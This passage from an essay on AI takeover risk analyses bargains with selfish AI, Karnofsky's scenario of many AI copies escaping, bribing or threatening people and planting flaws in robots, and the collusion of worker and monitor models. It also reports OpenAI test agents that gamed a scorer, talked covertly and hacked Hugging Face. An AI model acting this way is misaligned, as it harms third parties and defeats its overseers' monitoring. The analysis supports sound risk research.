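A poor settlement is worth accepting if the only alternative is extinction, but people deciding whether to build such an AI can also wait. The chance of a settlement is a good reason to build it only if the settlement would leave us better off than we are now, or if someone else is sure to build it anyway.

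### How long could an agreement last?

A selfish AI will keep an agreement as long as it would lose more by breaking it. Suppose an AI gives up 10 units of value a year by leaving people their land and energy, and at first gains 80 a year from their work. If machines improve so fast that the value of this work halves every year, it will fall to 10 after three years, and from then on the AI will lose by continuing to trade. If the value halves every ten years, the AI will gain from trade for thirty years. Doubling the starting value of human work would add only one more halving, which is one year in the first case and ten in the second.

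The damage people could do in a fight might make the agreement last longer, but that damage would also shrink as the AI pulled ahead. People could try to preserve the threat by setting up a system to destroy factories and data centres if the AI broke the agreement. An AI that was improving quickly would then have a reason to keep the agreement until it learned how to disable the system.

Agreements can also fail early if both sides expect them to end. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model depends on the number of exchanges not being fixed. If both sides knew that the thousandth exchange would be the last, each would plan to attack at that point. Each would then want to attack one exchange sooner, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about when human work will lose its value reduces this problem, but people who expect to lose their bargaining power soon may still want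 to attack first.

If a takeoff lasted only a few years, self-interest alone would probably not hold an AI to an agreement for much longer than that. A slow takeoff might give us decades, or perhaps longer if many AIs relied on the same laws that protected us. An agreement could last indefinitely if the AI kept its promises even when it would gain by breaking them, but people would have to train that disposition into it before it became too powerful to correct.

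## Could AI no more capable than a person overpower humanity?

AI could become too powerful to correct without becoming smarter than a person, because there could be very many copies of it. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate one worker, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI almost immediately. The copies can work day and night, they may think faster than people, and the developer can give all of them what one has learned.

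### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on his book, quotes his example of a brain simulated at 10,000 times its natural speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence gets its strength from the number of minds in it. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls companies the closest thing to one today. A quality superintelligence thinks differently from us and reaches conclusions that people cannot, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Superintelligence*.

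AI of human ability could become superintelligent in speed and in numbers without any gain in quality. But the comparable-power argument relies on quality, because its premise is that a superintelligence would use sources of energy that people cannot reach or even imagine. A million fast AI engineers of human ability would start with the physics in our textbooks. They might find a better source of energy sooner than we would, but until then they would need electricity from the same power stations as everyone else.

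### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined the AI company Anthropic, made the case about numbers in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside why AI systems might work together to overthrow humanity and asks whether they would win if they did. He assumes that each can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

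His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing that went into training could then pay for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6% of the number of working-age people in the world and over 100 times the number in the American armed forces.

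The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same computing would run only 30 million copies. A commenter asked how a developer that had spent nearly its whole budget on training could afford to run anything. Karnofsky replied that once the AI proved so valuable, somebody would probably provide at least that much money again.

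The copies could then earn money as programmers, scientists and traders, rent more computers, and work out how to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could reach billions. People could switch the computers off, so the copies would need a headquarters that was hard to shut down. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to get them to rent buildings and servers. They might also break into a company's systems and pretend to still be doing the company's work, or make a deal with a government. From a safe base, they could develop weapons and build robots with hidden flaws that let the copies take control later.

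Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily prevent a takeover. If most of the world's computers were running other things, a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto them, a situation Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

None of these steps requires exceptional intelligence. Criminals of ordinary intelligence already rent servers under false names and break into companies. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them. The comparison is a good answer to the view that a mind without a body is harmless, but it leaves out our main advantage over AIs, which is that we could unplug them.

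### How many AI workers could existing computers run?

Karnofsky had to guess what hardware would exist in 2036. Researchers can now base their estimates on existing chips, though they still have to decide how much output counts as one worker's.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the nonprofit Epoch AI, made this calculation for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model could produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so this output would match about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure OpenAI could run only 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% chance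 that the true figure lay between 400,000 and about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by what a human brain is thought to use, gives only about 100,000.

Other estimates count different things. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, works partly from customers' worldwide spending on AI. An October 2026 report by Jason Li of Epoch AI, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, works from shipments of the memory that AI chips use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicts what one leading company might do with a small part of its computers.

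| Estimate | What it covers | Number of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The computing used to train the first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's computers for running models | 7 million |
| 01.me, early 2026 | The whole world | 6.8 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Memory shipped through 2027 | 33 million to 171 million at once, or billions with efficient open models |
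| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing at the end of 2027 | About 1 million, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person |

The worldwide figure for early 2026 is no larger than the figure for OpenAI alone a few months earlier, mainly because the two figures are based on different definitions. The worker in the blog post produces almost 3 million tokens in an eight-hour day, 12 times as many as it would take to write out a person's thoughts.

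These AIs count as workers only on tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on Epoch's index of AI ability, real tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee. Any one company also has far fewer agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, than these totals suggest. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026.

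The hardware to run millions of AI workers therefore exists before AI that can fully replace a human employee. If a developer trains such an AI, the developer will not have to wait for the number of AI workers to grow, because it can run the new model on the computers that now run the old one.

### What a million copies could do

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone runs a million copies of an AI as able as a competent professional. Each thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of 8. Together they do the work of

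1,000,000 × 10 × (24 / 8) = 30 million

people. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million. If there were only enough computers for a tenth of the copies, they would do the work of 3 million people.

The answer changes much more if half of every job needs a human. A project that would take a person 60 working days then takes 31, because the AI finishes its half in a day and the person still needs 30 days for the rest. The number of human helpers also limits how much the AI can do. Thirty million workers' worth of AI would need 30 million people beside it, and with only 10,000 helpers it could do no more than another 10,000 people's work. This could cripple AIs trying to take over in secret with a limited number of recruits.

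Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of the code is now one bottleneck there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that AI made the staff's work only about 1.55 times as fast.

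How much of a company's work humans still do is a poor guide to how much help AIs would need if they stopped taking orders. People review the code an AI writes because they want to keep control of the AI, and a group of AIs working against us would skip that step. They would still need people mostly for physical work and for anything that depends on a person's signature or trust.

The speedup from adding more minds can also be limited. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Forethought's *Will Compute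 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an economic formula in which unlimited AI researchers, with no extra computers, make AI software improve at most about 30 times as fast as it does now. Even at that limit, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

Thirty million is still only 0.6% of the world's five billion people of working age, but almost none of those people work on guarding against AI. By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total in 2025. AIs that put all their effort into a few fields, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons, could outnumber the human specialists in those fields long before they outnumbered humanity.

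### Electricity, chips and repairs

The most serious obstacle is that AI runs on chips and power stations that people make and maintain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022. A few governments could therefore cut off most of the supply, and power stations would not run for long without their staff.

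Rogue AIs could run for years on existing chips, but they would need electricity. Hospitals, water pumps and banks use the same grids, so people would hesitate to shut them down, especially if it was unclear which computers the rogue copies were using. The AIs would also need people to run the power stations. They might keep those crews at work by controlling the payroll or by having a weapon people feared. Governments have long depended on farmers and miners in a similar way, without giving them much say.

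AI's dependence on human crews for electricity protects people better from extinction than from disempowerment. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. Like the protection from trade, though, this one would last only until machines could replace the crews.

A shortage of robots makes the same difficulty worse. Karnofsky expects AIs without robots to use human allies and to operate whatever machines they can reach over a network. People accept jobs from employers they have never met, and most would not know what they were helping to build. That might be enough to assemble one laboratory or server room. Building an entire industrial economy this way is much less plausible, because thousands of people would have to order unusual parts, inspect sites and answer officials' questions.

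Thinking ten times as fast would not speed up physical work much either, because concrete would still take just as long to set. The need for physical work is the best reason to think that human-level AI could stay weaker than humanity for some time after it outnumbered people.

### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the AIs cooperating. One reader of his essay objected that even a small difference in goals might set two powerful systems against each other, which could give people time to react. Karnofsky thought there was no clear answer, but that AIs built in very similar ways had at least a reasonable chance of sharing goals or finding it easier to cooperate with one another than with us.

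Copies would find it easy to coordinate, since they start out identical and can share everything they write. Trammell expects them not to need the years of education that human researchers do. But identical copies could still have conflicting interests. If each wants computing time for itself, they will compete for the same chips. Copies would be natural allies only if they all wanted the world to be a certain way and did not much care which of them brought it about.

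People could try to turn some of the copies into informers. If each of a million copies had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the plot, and they decided independently, we would expect about 100 reports, and the plot would almost certainly fail. But identical minds in similar situations will tend to decide alike, so there might be no reports, or hundreds of thousands.

This similarity would also make the group less clever than its size suggests. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, because they would all have had Einstein's biases. If three human experts each have a one in five chance of missing a flaw in a plan, independently of one another, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot could all miss it one time in five. Anyone who found a trick that fooled one copy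 could probably use it on the rest. Developers may learn to make AI teams more varied, but the AIs would then be more likely to disagree about what to do with humanity.

### AI on the human side

People could have other AIs helping them. If 1% of the million copies in the illustration rebelled, they would do the work of 300,000 people, while the loyal copies would do the work of 29.7 million. The loyal copies would also have the law, the armed forces and the owners of the computers on their side. Attackers do have an advantage because they need only one way in. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models have already hacked another company, Hugging Face. But equally able defenders could look for the same weaknesses and repair them first.

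Anthropic uses this kind of defence on its own agents. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. Mint reports that in August 2026 the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Many of the blocked actions may have been innocent mistakes. Each week a separate system selects roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

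So people directly examine very little of what the agents do and have to trust the monitors. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs won't protect us if the AIs collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to work together. A company that used the same model as worker and monitor would face this risk. Using an older or differently trained model as the monitor would make the two less likely to conspire, though an older model might be easier to deceive.

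How much protection loyal AI gives us therefore depends on how widespread misalignment is. If faults arise separately in each AI, a rebellion by human-level AI would probably fail, because most AIs would be on our side. But if the same fault in training has affected nearly all of them, using more AI for defence makes our position worse.

### Individual skill and the balance of power

"Human-comparable" may describe what one copy of an AI can do, but the balance of power between AI and humanity could shift without any copy becoming more capable. A thousand human-level AIs under close supervision would be far weaker than humanity, but several billion with their own power stations and robots would probably be far stronger.

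Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 7 million AI workers would grow to outnumber everyone of working age in a little over four years. Chip factories still depend on people, who could limit that growth, but only for as long as they agreed to.

A large enough population of human-level AIs could become sure of defeating us with little loss to itself and still need what we need. Its members would be no cleverer than before, and they would still run on chips and electricity. They might lose interest in our power stations once they had invented something better, but until then they would depend on the same resources as we do. This is a problem for the argument that only AI of comparable power is dangerous, because that argument implies that AIs so much stronger than us would have no further use for what we have.

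## Would a takeoff pass through a period of comparable power?

How long AI and humanity would have comparable power depends partly on how quickly AI improves once it can do the work of the people who build it. Yudkowsky has long expected a fast takeoff. In his view, an AI that was better than people at AI research would use each improvement to find the next, and might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or days. Humanity would then face a superintelligence after having almost no experience with AI of roughly human ability.

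Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson have argued for a more gradual takeoff. Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to come from many firms that buy and copy one another's ideas, so that no single project would leave the rest of the world behind. Christiano expected slightly weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived. In 2018 he proposed that in a slow takeoff, the world economy would finish doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this would be very fast, since an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

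A gradual takeoff can still happen soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. He is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

A third view is that AI passes people in different skills at different times, so there is no single moment of equality. According to Mother Jones, the best models were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics by late 2026. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests, its staff found none of the results useful. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the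 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a new OpenAI model that can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

If AI progresses unevenly, the period of comparable power could last much longer than the time it spends near human level at any one skill. Suppose AI overtakes people at breaking into computers in 2026, at designing weapons in 2029, and at running mines and factories in 2036. It might be able to do humanity serious harm from 2029, but people could still cripple it until 2036 by refusing to work for it. Comparable power would then last seven years, even if AI went from average to unbeatable at each skill within months.

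### What would make the feedback speed up or die out?

AI developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next model. If the next model is better at this work, it can help build its successor sooner. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much more research a better AI can do, and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

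Suppose that the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes 12 months. The AI can then do twice as much research each month. If the second doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the first, the AI will finish it in 9 months, and the third in less than 7. Even an endless series of these shrinking periods adds up to only

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months,

so the AI's ability would grow without limit within four years if nothing else got in the way. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and the tenth takes 38 years. The feedback still helps, but it dies out. The dividing line in this example is a factor of two.

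Nobody knows the true factor, and it could change as researchers use up the easy ideas. The AI also needs chips for its experiments, and it can't double its supply of chips by reasoning alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the feedback to be strong. They estimate that developers' capacity to run AI models of a given ability grows about 25-fold a year, because available computing power grows 2.5-fold and models become ten times as efficient. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI research effort kept growing 25-fold a year, it would go from a tenth of the human total to ten times that total in about 17 months.

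They expect this to speed up some fields more than others. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. An AI could therefore be far ahead of us in theoretical work while its power to change the physical world grew much more slowly.

A takeoff could also stall partway. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other inputs, probably well within a decade. If AI were only about as powerful as humanity at that point, and better algorithms didn't make up for the slower growth in computing, AI and humanity could remain evenly matched for a long time.

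### How quickly is AI improving?

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

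The longest time-horizon estimates are the least reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A test with few tasks that long can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. The November update added longer tasks, but measuring how long people take to do them is hard. In its earlier analysis, METR had to estimate the time for some tasks because no human tester had succeeded at them.

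ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much this uncertainty mattered. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We can therefore be more confident about how fast the horizon is growing than about how long it is.

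Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at which models succeed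 80% of the time. By that conversion, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, roughly in line with METR's figures.

Naam thinks both measures are misleading about real work. He calculates that inside Google, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes, and inside OpenAI, about 16 minutes. Estimates based on test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If horizons in real work were growing as fast as the test-based estimates, they would lag by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon in real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

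OpenAI's figures for success at tasks of a fixed length look more impressive. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing some of the code that runs finished models. Staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

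### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Two months later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main conclusions were that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

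METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone made progress

1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72

times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

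This result should be treated with caution for several reasons. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

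OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. Its researchers also told the company that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind its newest models.

Even if METR is right, a doubled pace is not yet an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising because of what AI has already achieved. If AI help doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed constant, ten years of progress would take five. METR saw no clear evidence of obstacles that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident that it had found them all.

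### What do forecasters expect?

The METR report had a large effect on some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, all predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's previous median date was about 2030.

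They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against expecting superintelligence that year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has said publicly that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects AI systems produced by such a feedback loop to be able to overpower humanity very easily.

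Sceptics described in Mother Jones accept that AI may transform society but doubt it will do so this quickly. Recent progress has depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and better AI researchers might not be enough to produce an explosion. Naam's figures from inside AI companies support this view. The METR report supports the faster forecasts, but it would be easier to rely on if more of its evidence were public. We should also be cautious about planning around a particular date when a forecast can change by three years after one report.

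### How long might the middle stage last?

Suppose, for illustration, that AI reaches power comparable to ours when its time horizon is one working week, and is far beyond us when its horizon is about a thousand times as long. It could then, working alone, succeed half the time at tasks that take a person around 20 years. Getting from the first point to the second would take about ten doublings of the time horizon.

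| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR in January 2026, for models since 2024 | 2.4 years |
| 3.6 months | The November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3 years |
| 4 months | METR's earlier chart, as Newsroom America reports it | 3.3 years |
| 207 days | Close to METR's original estimate of seven months | 5.7 years |

These figures assume a steady pace. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, all ten would take just under two years. If each took 10% more time, they would take nearly five. All of these periods are much longer than the few days Yudkowsky considers possible, but even five years is short compared with the time governments take to negotiate a major treaty and put it into effect.

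Time horizon does not measure power, though the illustration treats it as if it did. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and an AI can be excellent at software without controlling a power station. A million copies of an AI with a one-week horizon could also be far more powerful than a single copy of an AI with a one-year horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know what horizon an AI would need just to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

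A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to what an AI could achieve against opponents. If a secret plan has 20 steps and any failure would expose it, an AI that succeeds at each step half the time has about a one in a million chance of completing the plan. At 99% per step, it has an 82% chance. An AI could therefore go from harmless to very dangerous as its reliability improved, with little change in the length of the tasks it could sometimes complete.

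Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. We have no scale that measures improvements in AI in equal units, the way degrees measure increases in temperature. A test may show which of two models is better, but not whether the difference is large. So we can't tell from a smooth line on a graph whether AI's power will also grow smoothly.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

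The middle stage ends in AI's favour when an AI, or a group of AIs working together, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. A takeoff can turn a small lead into this advantage. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

A five-year lead may not be enough to take control of the world. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not do so, which shows that a country can be ahead in the most important weapon without being able to defeat everyone. But it had few bombs at first, and its leaders may not have wanted to use them that way, so a larger lead might still be enough.

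The dispute about AI is largely over whether it could overcome nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that a superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through, so that the country that had it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. Fearon replies that the country's rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. This disagreement helps explain why Delaney and his commenter gave such different odds that a superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

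Others argue that rivals would steal the leader's secrets before the lead became decisive. Spying might restore the balance between two countries, but it would do less to restore the balance between AI and humanity. If China stole a misaligned American AI and ran it, both countries would have the same problem, and the AI would be running on more computers.

A misaligned AI might also need a smaller lead than a country would. A country must defeat its rivals from outside, while an AI that already managed both sides' factories and communications could act from within. But an AI that still depended on human crews might be able to win a war some years before it could survive without them.

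### Which side should want a fast takeoff?

Each kind of takeoff looks different to each of the three positions in this debate.

| Takeoff | Comparable-power argument | Wide-gap argument | Bargaining view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Best, because the dangerous stage is short | Worst, because people have no time to find and correct faults | Bad, because the balance disappears before anyone can rely on it |
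| Gradual | Worst, because rivalry has years in which to turn into war | Better, if people use the time to make AI safe | Best, if power shifts in small enough steps |
| Uneven | Dangerous until AI no longer needs what we have | Dangerous as soon as AI excels at the skills that matter in a conflict | Hopeful while each side can do something that the other cannot |

If AI threatens our existence only while it is about as powerful as we are, we should want to get through that stage quickly. If each year of comparable power carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, ten years would carry about a 40% chance. Someone convinced by the comparable-power argument would therefore have a reason to oppose slowing down at that stage, even though many people who worry about AI consider a slower takeoff safer.

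Acting on this would mean betting that the argument is right. Suppose that if it is wrong, a fast takeoff has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, while a slow one has a 50% chance because it gives people more time to make AI safe. With these invented figures, the fast takeoff is the better choice only if we are more than about 46% sure the argument is right. If each year of comparable power carries a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of 5%, we would need to be more than about 78% sure.

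The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay the same if the takeoff is faster. A sudden shift in power can itself cause a war, for the reasons Fearon and Powell gave, so compressing ten years of change into one might concentrate much of the danger in that year. A defender of the comparable-power argument should want a takeoff that is too fast for anyone to react to or that surprises everybody, but nobody knows how to arrange either.

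Fast progress in intelligence might not shorten the period of comparable power. If AI became superintelligent in research within a year but took ten years to build its own mines, chip factories and power stations, it would need our resources and work for most of that decade, and would still have reasons to fear us despite its superior intelligence. The whole decade would then be dangerous according to the comparable-power argument, and the fast takeoff would have made our opponent much cleverer during it.

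### What would slowing down change?

By late 2026, some of the companies building AI supported proposals to slow its development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in a September essay to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

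A pause in AI development would lengthen whichever stage of a takeoff it began in, so its timing matters. A pause while AI is still much weaker than humanity would lengthen the safest stage on all three views. Someone who accepts the comparable-power argument could support that pause and still want to move quickly once it ended. On that argument, the worst time to pause would be when AI and humanity have comparable power, because the pause would prolong the dangerous stage. On the bargaining view, the same pause would preserve the balance that makes agreements possible. Someone who fears a wide gap would welcome a pause at either point, as long as it began before AI could overpower us.

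If developers halved the pace rather than stopping, from one doubling every 3.6 months to one every 7.2, ten doublings would take six years instead of three. That would double the time available for safety research, but also the time spent at comparable power, if AI had reached that stage. Power would shift less in each period, though, and Powell's work suggests that smaller shifts make a preventive war less likely.

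The effect of a pause also depends on what developers stop doing. Suppose they stop training more capable models for two years, while the computing power available to run AI keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. By the end of the pause, they would have more than six times as much computing power, and could use it to train and run new models on a much larger scale. The pause would delay the takeoff but then make it faster. A defender of the comparable-power argument might like that result, but anyone who wanted a gradual takeoff would also need to limit the growth of computing power.

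A pause now is easier to justify than a pause later because it does not depend on knowing which side is right. But nobody can say exactly when a period of comparable power will begin, and AI's uneven skills make its start easy to miss. Companies also keep their newest models private for months, so governments and the public may be judging the balance of power from outdated systems.

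## Do present AI systems behave like rivals?

By late 2026, AI systems could outdo people at mathematics and break into real companies' computers, although they were still far less powerful than humanity as a whole. If AI starts to compete with us as it nears our level, these systems might show early signs of it. In the best-documented incidents, they harmed people or tried to because they were trying to succeed in a test, not out of hostility toward those people.

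### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tests called ExploitGym. In each test, an agent has to use a particular security flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It intended the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

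After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of software.

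The agents could have passed their tests without any of this. Within hours of starting to talk, they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had got its flag. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents only had to submit the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to try to find out how the scorer worked.

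An AI model classified the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, but the overall pattern matches what Hugging Face found. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

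The agents harmed Hugging Face without being its rivals in the sense we have been using. The company had not threatened them, and information isn't scarce in the way that electricity is, since the company still had everything they copied. Unlike Hawking's engineer, though, the agents chose their victim, because they thought it held something useful. They were more like a student who breaks into a stranger's office to look for the marking scheme.

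Instrumental convergence also appeared on a small scale. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in passwords or equipment that the whole group could use, and some reasoned that general abilities would help their peers. The agents' final goal was to pass a test, and controlling other people's computers looked like a means to it.

A defender of the comparable-power argument might reply that this was a blunder, and that a cleverer AI would have realised that nobody was checking. That is a fair point about this attack, but the agents could easily have been right that someone was checking, and even a much cleverer AI can't complete an impossible task. An AI that insists on a pass it can't earn honestly has a reason to cheat however clever it is, and a cleverer one would be better at breaking in.

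### Did the agents know that they were doing wrong?

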